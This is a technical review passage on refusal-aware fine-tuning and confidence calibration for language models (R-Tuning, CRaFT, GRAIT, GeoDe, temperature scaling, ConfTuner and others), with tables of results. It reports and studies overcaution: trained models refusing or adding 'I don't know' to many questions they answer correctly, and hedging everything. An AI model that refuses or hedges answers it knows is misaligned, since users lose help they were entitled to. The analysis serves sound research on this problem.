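Most users never say how serious an error would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model usually has to infer it from the question or rely on a threshold its developer chose. A single threshold will produce too many guesses for some users and too many refusals for others.

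## Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know"

Developers can also teach abstention without rewards, by having a model imitate examples in which "I don't know" is the right response. Choosing the examples is hard because nobody has a list of what a model knows. Developers infer it from the model's own answers, and any mistakes they make end up in the training data.

### How the method works

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced what researchers now call refusal-aware fine-tuning. In its usual form, it has four steps:

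1. The model answers every question in a training set.
2. The developer sorts the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
3. The examples for the first group keep the correct answer. In the second group, "I don't know" replaces it.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on a mixture of the two groups.

In step 3, the main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" if the model had got the question right or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. Replacing the answer was only a variant, but much of the later work uses it.

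Zhang and colleagues tested their models on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions about invented concepts. The models refused 87% to 99% of them, but a model that refused every question would score 100%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) applied R-Tuning to a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, and also measured how often it expressed doubt about answerable questions. On one of the same test sets, the model added "I don't know" to its responses to all the unanswerable questions and 94% of the answerable ones.

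### Why it causes over-refusal

One cause is that a single answer is a noisy measure of knowledge. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the question has a 40% chance of being labelled "I don't know". Two such questions get opposite labels 48% of the time, although the model knows both equally well. Averaging over ten answers reduces the noise, but a 50% cutoff still gives opposite labels to a question the model gets right four times out of ten and one it gets right six times out of ten.

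Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this static conflict. They compared questions by their hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. Many questions labelled "I don't know" had hidden states very similar to those of questions labelled with ordinary answers. A model that learns to refuse one question in such a pair may start to refuse the other.

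They also describe a dynamic conflict, in which fine-tuning changes what a model can answer but the labels still reflect the model before training. To measure this, they briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, without teaching it new facts. Among multiple-choice questions where the model had given the right answer a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. On open trivia questions, the share was only 12%. Both figures overstate how many labels had become wrong, because they include any rise, however small, and small random changes alone would raise about half of the multiple-choice probabilities.

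Noisy or outdated labels can also make a model answer questions it should refuse, so they don't fully explain why it refuses too often. The proportion of "I don't know" examples may matter as much. Zhu and colleagues used four of them for every ordinary answer, even though Llama 3 got about two thirds of the questions right. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) varied this proportion in *Purging the Gray Zone* and found that a larger share lowered both accuracy and the error rate.

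### Two remedies that increased refusals

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, removes examples likely to cause either conflict. It drops questions the model got wrong but was improving on during the brief fine-tuning. From the rest, it keeps the known questions the model was most certain about and the unknown ones it was least certain about.

Many of the same researchers then developed *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which uses gradients to estimate how training on one example affects the model's response to another question. An example's gradient shows how the model's weights would have to change to make the desired response more likely. The influence of a training example on a test question is the learning rate multiplied by how far their gradients point in the same direction. Training on the example helps with the question if the gradients point the same way and has no effect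 if they are at right angles.

GRAIT uses this formula twice. It first selects the "I don't know" examples whose gradients are closest to the average for all such examples, because these should teach refusal most efficiently. It then estimates how much each example would encourage refusal on questions the model gets wrong, subtracts the same estimate for questions the model gets right, and gives more weight to examples with a larger difference.

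The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, trained on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. ARC is a set of science questions not used in training.

| | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: refused | ARC: right | ARC: wrong | ARC: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% | 80.6% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Untrained, told it may say "I don't know" | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33% | 65.3% | 14.4% | 20% |
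| R-Tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 15% | 79.4% | 16.2% | 4% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37% | 74.1% | 12.7% | 13% |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 43% | 70.2% | 8.7% | 21% |

Both papers present their methods as remedies for over-refusal, but both made the model refuse more often than R-Tuning did and answer fewer questions correctly. Neither paper reports how often the model refused questions it had previously answered correctly. The share of its original right answers that it lost gives a rough estimate, which on MMLU was 4% with R-Tuning, 20% with CRaFT and 25% with GRAIT. Compared with R-Tuning, GRAIT gave 13.5 fewer right answers and 14.7 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so nearly half of its additional refusals replaced a right answer.

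The researchers call this an improvement based on their Truthful Helpfulness Score, which is accuracy minus the product of the error rate and the untrained model's ratio of right to wrong answers. On MMLU that ratio is about 2, so the score is 20 for R-Tuning, 34 for CRaFT and 36 for GRAIT. Refusing at random reduces right and wrong answers by the same proportion and scores 0, so the score is a useful test for blanket hedging. But it can rise while over-refusal gets worse, as long as errors fall fast enough.

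GRAIT's weighting, the part aimed at over-refusal, raised accuracy slightly, by 0.3 to 1.7 points in eight comparisons. A larger gain may not be possible with this approach, because examples that encouraged refusal on unknown questions nearly always encouraged it on known ones too (correlation 0.886). Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal "can only be alleviated".

Accuracy can fall after this training for reasons other than refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on ordinary trivia answers, without any "I don't know" examples, lowered its accuracy on similar questions from 67% to 60%, even though it refused none of them. R-Tuning lowered accuracy to 57%, so about two thirds of that loss may be a side effect of fine-tuning on trivia answers.

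### A model that refused one kind of false answer but not another

Better selection of examples can't help much if right and wrong answers look alike inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that many wrong answers do look like right ones. They had Llama 3 8B complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may answer "Chicago", which is wrong but strongly linked to Obama. For an obscure person, it may name a city with no link to them.

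To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. They called an error associated if this changed the model's prediction more than it did, on average, for right answers, and unassociated if it did not. Of 12,293 answers, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

They then fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. For well-known subjects, it therefore refused about as often when it would have been right as when it would have been wrong. When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new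 questions with associated errors and 23.5% of those with unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues explain this through the model's hidden states, which they say mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, true or false. The model recalls "Chicago" in the same way it recalls a correct fact. When it has little to recall, its hidden states form a separate cluster, and fine-tuning can teach it to say "I don't know" when its hidden state falls in that cluster. A simple classifier that read the final hidden state separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. For token probabilities, the figures were 0.86 and 0.49.

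Part of this difference follows from the researchers' decision to sort the errors by how much the model relied on the subject's name. However, other measurements, such as how strongly the model represents the name, show the same pattern. The sorting may also explain some of the over-refusal. The researchers set the cutoff at the average reliance for right answers, so many right answers presumably fell below it and resembled unassociated errors.

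Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors, but 29% of errors about the people and things with the most Wikipedia views. Tests that use obscure facts will therefore make refusal training look more effective than it is on the subjects people probably ask about most.

### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

The 2026 paper that tested R-Tuning on Llama 3.2 3B also proposes a remedy, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. The model answers each training question five times, and a second model judges the answers. Questions it always gets right have full weight in training. Those it never gets right have a sixth of that weight, and only they get the "I don't know" label. As in the original R-Tuning, the model gives an answer first and then adds the label if it applies.

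This makes over-refusal easy to measure. It is the share of right answers to which the model adds "I don't know". The table compares the two methods on general questions (HaluEval), medical exam questions (MedQA) and science questions (SciQ). The last two rows are calculated from the others, with a right answer plus "I don't know" treated as declined.

| | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
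| Right answers with "I don't know": R-Tuning | 50% | 75% | 44% |
| Right answers with "I don't know": weighted | 11% | 22% | 4% |
| Wrong answers with "I don't know": R-Tuning | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Wrong answers with "I don't know": weighted | 56% | 51% | 22% |
| Accuracy: ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0% | 20.4% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy: R-Tuning | 15% | 5% | 36% |
| Accuracy: weighted | 26% | 15% | 60% |

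The weighted method removed most of the over-refusal but also missed many more errors. On SciQ, the model gave 78% of its wrong answers without warning. The method lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports a loss of at most 2 points because it counts right answers as correct even when the model adds "I don't know".

Much of the change could come from a higher threshold for expressing doubt. d′, a standard measure from signal detection theory, corrects for the threshold if confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers. d′ rises from about 1.2 to 1.4 on HaluEval, 0.6 to 0.8 on MedQA and 0.8 to 1.0 on SciQ. Discrimination between right and wrong answers therefore probably improved, but by much less than the drop in over-refusal suggests.

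The stricter rule for labelling a question as unknown probably accounts for most of that drop. The weights had a smaller effect. With equal weights, the model added "I don't know" to 22% of its right answers on HaluEval, compared with 50% for R-Tuning and 11% with the weights. Developers can adopt the rule without the weights, though they still have to collect several answers to each question.

### Removing borderline examples

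An and colleagues leave borderline questions out of the fine-tuning data. Their method, GeoDe, uses 10,000 trivia questions to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the model will answer correctly. The probe separates known from unknown questions with a flat boundary. They then apply the probe to the remaining questions, keep the 25% farthest from the boundary, and fine-tune the model to answer those on the known side and refuse those on the unknown side. Close to the boundary, the probe was little better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6.

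On new trivia questions, this improved the results slightly. The researchers combine two scores, one for answering questions the untrained model got right and one for refusing those it got wrong. With Qwen3-8B, GeoDe scored 77.6 on the combined measure and R-Tuning scored 75.0. The score fell to 73.2 when they trained on the 25% of questions nearest to the boundary. R-Tuning scored 76.2 when it kept only questions answered right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so nearly half of the improvement did not require a probe.

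These scores do not show the loss in accuracy, which An and colleagues report only for a harder test. In that test, they gave the models a passage containing the answer along with each question, although the training had not included passages. The probe's input was the hidden state either at the end of the question or after the model's answer. The last column is an estimate from the printed scores, accurate to within about three points.

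| | Right | Wrong | Refused, out of questions the untrained model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 19% |
| Probe after the question, borderline examples kept | 67.3% | 13.0% | 14% |
| Probe after the question, borderline examples removed | 51.5% | 9.2% | 31% |
| Probe after the answer, borderline examples kept | 54.8% | 11.9% | 24% |
| Probe after the answer, borderline examples removed | 55.8% | 9.2% | 23% |

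Removing borderline examples reduced errors with both probes. With the first probe, it also more than doubled over-refusal and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Neither happened with the second probe.

An experiment with GRAIT suggests why removal can lower accuracy so much. When Zhu and colleagues chose the known examples at random, the model got 61% of MMLU right and 21% wrong. When they kept only the known questions it was best at, it got 50% right and 7% wrong. A model trained to answer only its easiest questions may learn to refuse all the others, including many it would probably get right.

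### Do models respond like people?

Arkes and colleagues gave people deceptively hard practice questions, which seemed to make them doubt their answers in general. Associated errors are a close equivalent for a model, because the subject is familiar but the answer that comes up most readily is wrong. After training on them, the model refused both kinds of error at fairly similar rates, 33% and 23.5%, which is consistent with general doubt. But the doubt was weak even after 1,000 examples, whereas five questions had been enough for people.

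Even without deception, training on unassociated errors, which mostly involve obscure subjects, also led the model to refuse 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. General doubt was much stronger in Llama 3.2 3B after R-Tuning, when the model added "I don't know" to 73% and 71% of its correct answers on two sets of questions unlike those in its training. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning reduced these rates to 20% and 17%, so how developers label and weight the examples matters a great deal.

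Training with GRAIT made Llama 3's refusals on MMLU more selective. Without this training, the model got 50.0% of questions right and 17.0% wrong when told it could say "I don't know". With it, the model got 50.4% right and only 6.9% wrong. Research on people suggests a different result, that training can lower confidence without improving monitoring, the ability to tell which answers are likely to be right.

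Zhang and colleagues offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and scored the ranking by average precision, which is higher when correct answers are nearer the top. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, average precision also rises with accuracy, so better monitoring may not explain all of the difference.

The improvement did not carry over to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the researchers used to test a model trained on trivia. With the instruction alone, the model answered 31.1% of the questions correctly and 38.6% incorrectly, while with GRAIT it answered 21.9% correctly and 38.8% incorrectly. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia answers also lowered accuracy to 21%, so lost skill may explain this result better than poor monitoring. None of these studies ran the two-direction test, which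 would require a model that starts out refusing too much.

Cheang and colleagues' results suggest when the finding on people applies. Before any refusal training, the model's hidden states already differed between unassociated errors and right answers, and fine-tuning taught the model to refuse based on that difference. The hidden states barely differed between associated errors and right answers, and in that case refusals after the same training were no more common for wrong answers than for right ones.

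## Changing stated confidence without changing the answers

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" changes which answers it gives, and some of the answers it stops giving were right. A developer who only wants the model's stated confidence to be more accurate can try to keep the answers unchanged. The simplest method applies a fixed formula to the model's probabilities after training. Other methods train a second model to judge the answers, or train the model itself to state its confidence more accurately.

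### Temperature scaling

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option and then converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, called the temperature, before that conversion. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this was often the most effective way to correct overconfident neural networks.

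Dividing the logits by 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The square roots are 0.894, 0.387 and 0.224, which add up to 1.505. Dividing each by that total gives 59%, 26% and 15%. Confidence in the first option falls by 21 percentage points, but that option still ranks first because a larger number always has a larger square root. Dividing the logits by any other positive number, called the temperature, also preserves the order, so accuracy doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits guarantees this.

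A yes-or-no confidence score has two options: the answer is right or it is wrong. A temperature of 2 lowers scores of 95%, 90% and 80% to 81%, 75% and 67%. Their order stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

With more than two options, the top answer to each question stays the same, but the ranking of these answers by confidence across questions can change. Suppose a model gives its top answer 64% on one question and each of three alternatives 12%. On another question, it gives its top answer 60% and the only alternative 40%. At temperature 2, the 64% becomes 43% and the 60% becomes 55%, which reverses their order. AUROC may move a little in either direction as a result, although the model has learned nothing about its answers.

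To choose the temperature, a developer collects questions with known answers that the model was not trained on, and finds the value that gives the best average log score. A modest set of questions is usually enough because there is only one number to fit. But if the set is very small, the model may get every question right, in which case the best temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by ruling out temperatures below 1.

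Temperature scaling also can't move a yes-or-no score across 50%. If a model states 90% confidence in answers that are right 30% of the time, even a very high temperature only lowers that to just above 50%. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another, so it can lower the confidence to 30%. It also preserves the order of the scores, as long as the multiplier is positive.

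Language models also have a temperature setting for generating text, and changing that setting changes the answers because it affects which tokens the model samples. To keep the answers the same, a developer has to rescale only the confidence, after the model has answered.

### The price of a fixed adjustment

For the model that gets 60% of its answers right and always states 90%, a temperature of about 5.4 turns every 90% into 60%. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated but still doesn't show which answers to check.

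On a harder task, the model might get 30% right and still state 90% confidence. The formula lowers this to 60%, which is still 30 points too high. On an easy task where the model gets 90% right, its original confidence would have been correct, and the formula makes it underconfident by 30 points. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used for fitting come from the same distribution as those the model will face later. If they don't, a fitted temperature can make calibration worse.

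People who get feedback on their confidence seem to adjust it in much the same way. The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained probably did so after their first report. A computer can fit a temperature to thousands of answers, so this adjustment is less likely than a person's to overshoot on similar questions. But neither adjustment uses any information about a particular answer beyond its original confidence.

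### Training a second model to judge the answers

A confidence classifier can use more information. Damani and colleagues trained one for a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned HotpotQA with a reward for correctness only. The classifier started as another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, without the HotpotQA training. It learned from examples to predict whether an answer was right from the question, the reasoning and the answer itself. The first model's weights stay the same, so its answers can't change, but every question now requires running two large models.

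The researchers trained one classifier with the log score and another with the Brier score. They also tried a linear probe, which takes much less compute and calculates the confidence as a weighted sum of the numbers in the answering model's final hidden state. They trained all three on HotpotQA questions and tested them on six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC |
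|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Full classifier, log score | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Full classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

On HotpotQA, both full classifiers improved discrimination as well as calibration. Temperature scaling could not have done both, because the stated confidence was always close to 100%. Much of the benefit disappeared on the new tasks.

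The results for individual tasks imply that the log-score classifier failed by giving roughly the same average confidence, about 75%, on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, though CommonsenseQA was far easier for the model. On SimpleQA, the model got 12% of the questions right and the classifier's ECE was 0.64. On CommonsenseQA, the model got 91% right and the classifier's ECE was 0.18, double the 0.09 obtained with the model's own stated confidence.

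The Brier-score classifier had the opposite problem of underconfidence. It did very well on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.06, because its confidence there was low. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its average confidence was only about 17%, while the model got 80% right. Its ECE of 0.63 was three times that of the overconfident model it was supposed to correct. Averaging the results over all six tasks would hide this severe overcorrection.

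### Why one classifier helped and another barely did

Ma and colleagues also trained a classifier, but it helped much less, lowering ECE on AIME 2024 only from 0.370 to 0.363. They conclude that correcting confidence after training isn't enough, because reinforcement learning has distorted the model's internal representations.

Their classifier, a small three-layer network, had far less information. It read only the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens and could not read the question or check the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, those probabilities varied little because the model's average confidence had risen above 98%. The classifier also learned from a different target, the model's average accuracy over repeated attempts at a question. Right and wrong attempts at the same question had the same target, so training did not teach the network to tell them apart.

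The closest comparison between the two classifiers is on MATH-500, because Damani and colleagues also trained a version of theirs on mathematics. That version had an AUROC of 0.77, while the small network had 0.52, lower than the 0.73 from the token probabilities themselves. The two classifiers judged different models, with accuracies of 59% and 90%, but most of the gap between their AUROCs probably comes from the classifiers.

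The difference in ECE has more to do with the tasks. The linear probe had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA even though it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On a familiar task, a classifier can get a low ECE just by learning how often the model is right. That doesn't work on AIME 2024, where the model got 43% right, compared with 90% on MATH-500. The full classifier also had trouble with unfamiliar tasks, and its ECE of 0.24 on them is the fairer comparison with 0.363.

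How useful the classifier looks also depends on the baseline. The 0.370 is the ECE of the token probabilities. When Ma and colleagues asked the same model to state its confidence, its ECE on AIME 2024 was 0.515, and the classifier looks considerably more useful against that baseline. AIME 2024 has so few problems that a change of 0.007 is meaningless in any case.

The two results are therefore compatible. A large classifier that reads the whole answer can improve discrimination between correct and incorrect answers on tasks like those it was trained on, while a small one that reads only token statistics may not. Neither can be relied on to transfer to other tasks. The experiment with the small network doesn't show that reinforcement learning damaged the model's internal representations, because the network read only the model's output probabilities.

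Size may matter because a large classifier can find the weak points in an answer by itself. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary solutions and on solutions that included a written analysis of what might be wrong. The analysis helped the two smaller classifiers but made little difference to the largest.

### ConfTuner

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the answering model itself to state its confidence more accurately. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100. The method calculates the Brier score that each of the 101 possible numbers would get, given whether the answer was right, and averages these scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave that number. Training adjusts the model to lower this average.

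Suppose the model has a 70% chance of writing 90 and a 30% chance of writing 50. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.08. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

The training needs no repeated sampling, because the calculation covers every possible number at once. It used 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each and took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows results before and after training, with averages for the four question sets not used in training.

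| | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Discrimination improved for all three models, even on new tasks. ConfTuner can improve discrimination because, as in RLCR, the loss depends on each answer separately. But the improvement was uneven. Although the loss is a proper scoring rule, Qwen remained badly calibrated even on its training task. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated reasoning steps, Ministral's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.18 while its AUROC stayed at 0.51, which looks like blanket hedging.

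The loss applies only to the confidence number, as in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method, so the answers can change only through the shared weights. Any change is probably slight. When Damani and colleagues took a finished model and trained only its written analysis and confidence, accuracy fell by about one point on both HotpotQA and new tasks, a drop that could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also ruled out drift completely by training Llama to state a confidence for answers written by an unmodified model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Averaged over all five sets of questions, calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.16 with GPT-4o's own stated confidence to 0.10 with Llama's. Discrimination (AUROC) improved only modestly, from 0.59 to 0.63.

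### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Many users would rather read "probably" than a percentage. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train models to choose such words according to how consistent their answers are. The method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, another program counts how many of the other nine do not contradict it. That share is the confidence in the answer.
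3. A table based on how people interpret words of uncertainty converts the confidence into a hedge. If seven of the nine agree, the confidence is 78% and the hedge is "quite likely". Above 90% it is "certain", and at 10% or below it is "impossible".
4. The developer adds the hedges to the answers and fine-tunes the model on all ten.

The hedge can be part of the sentence that gives the answer or a short sentence after it. This method doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Training on all ten answers, including the unusual ones, is meant to keep the model giving each answer as often as before.

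The researchers measured faithfulness, the match between how certain an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Training OLMo 2 13B, an open model, to put hedges inside the sentence raised its score from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of questions.

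Accuracy fell slightly:

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Hedge inside the sentence | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Hedge after the sentence | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

In these figures, an answer counts as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, however it is hedged. That is generous, because the trained model called its own suggestion "impossible" or "almost impossible" in more than half of its PopQA answers. A user who is told it is almost impossible that a certain person directed a film has not really received an answer.

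Eikema and colleagues checked whether training changed the spread of answers. They sampled 20 answers per question before and after training, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared how often each group appeared. The differences were close to those between two sets of samples from the unchanged model, so training largely preserved the spread. Putting the hedge after the sentence altered the spread less than rewording the prompt did.

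On about 10% of the PopQA questions, the model trained to hedge within the sentence was less faithful than before training. The largest losses were on questions it answered consistently, where it now sounded less certain than it should. The untrained model had sounded certain on almost every question, which was appropriate for these.

Faithfulness also differs from calibration. If a model always answers, wrongly, that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the method teaches it to express certainty in that answer. More consistent answers are usually more accurate, but the faithfulness score does not measure whether the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones.

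### Telling informative hedges from blanket hedging

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the hedges that models write without being asked. They gave 142 factual questions to five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters judged whether each answer was right and how uncertain it sounded.

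The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the hedges contained some information. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40% of the time. But AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When a question lacked the key detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed. They hedged 27% of their wrong guesses, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

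The 75.3% may be somewhat too high, because the raters grouped answers with mild qualifiers such as "likely" with plain statements. The raters also agreed only moderately when they first rated uncertainty, and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and rating the answers again.

The share of wrong answers without a hedge is a poor target for training, because a model can lower it by hedging more of everything. Suppose a developer added "I think" to a random half of the unhedged answers. The share would fall from 75% to 38%, but a hedge would become a weaker sign of error. The models would hedge 62% of their wrong answers and 56% of their right ones, so the gap between the two rates would halve from 14 points to 7. A hedged answer would be wrong 47% of the time instead of 64%.

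Informative hedging widens the gap between a model's hedging rates on wrong and right answers, while blanket hedging narrows it or leaves it unchanged. Measuring the gap requires checking the hedges on both kinds of answers.
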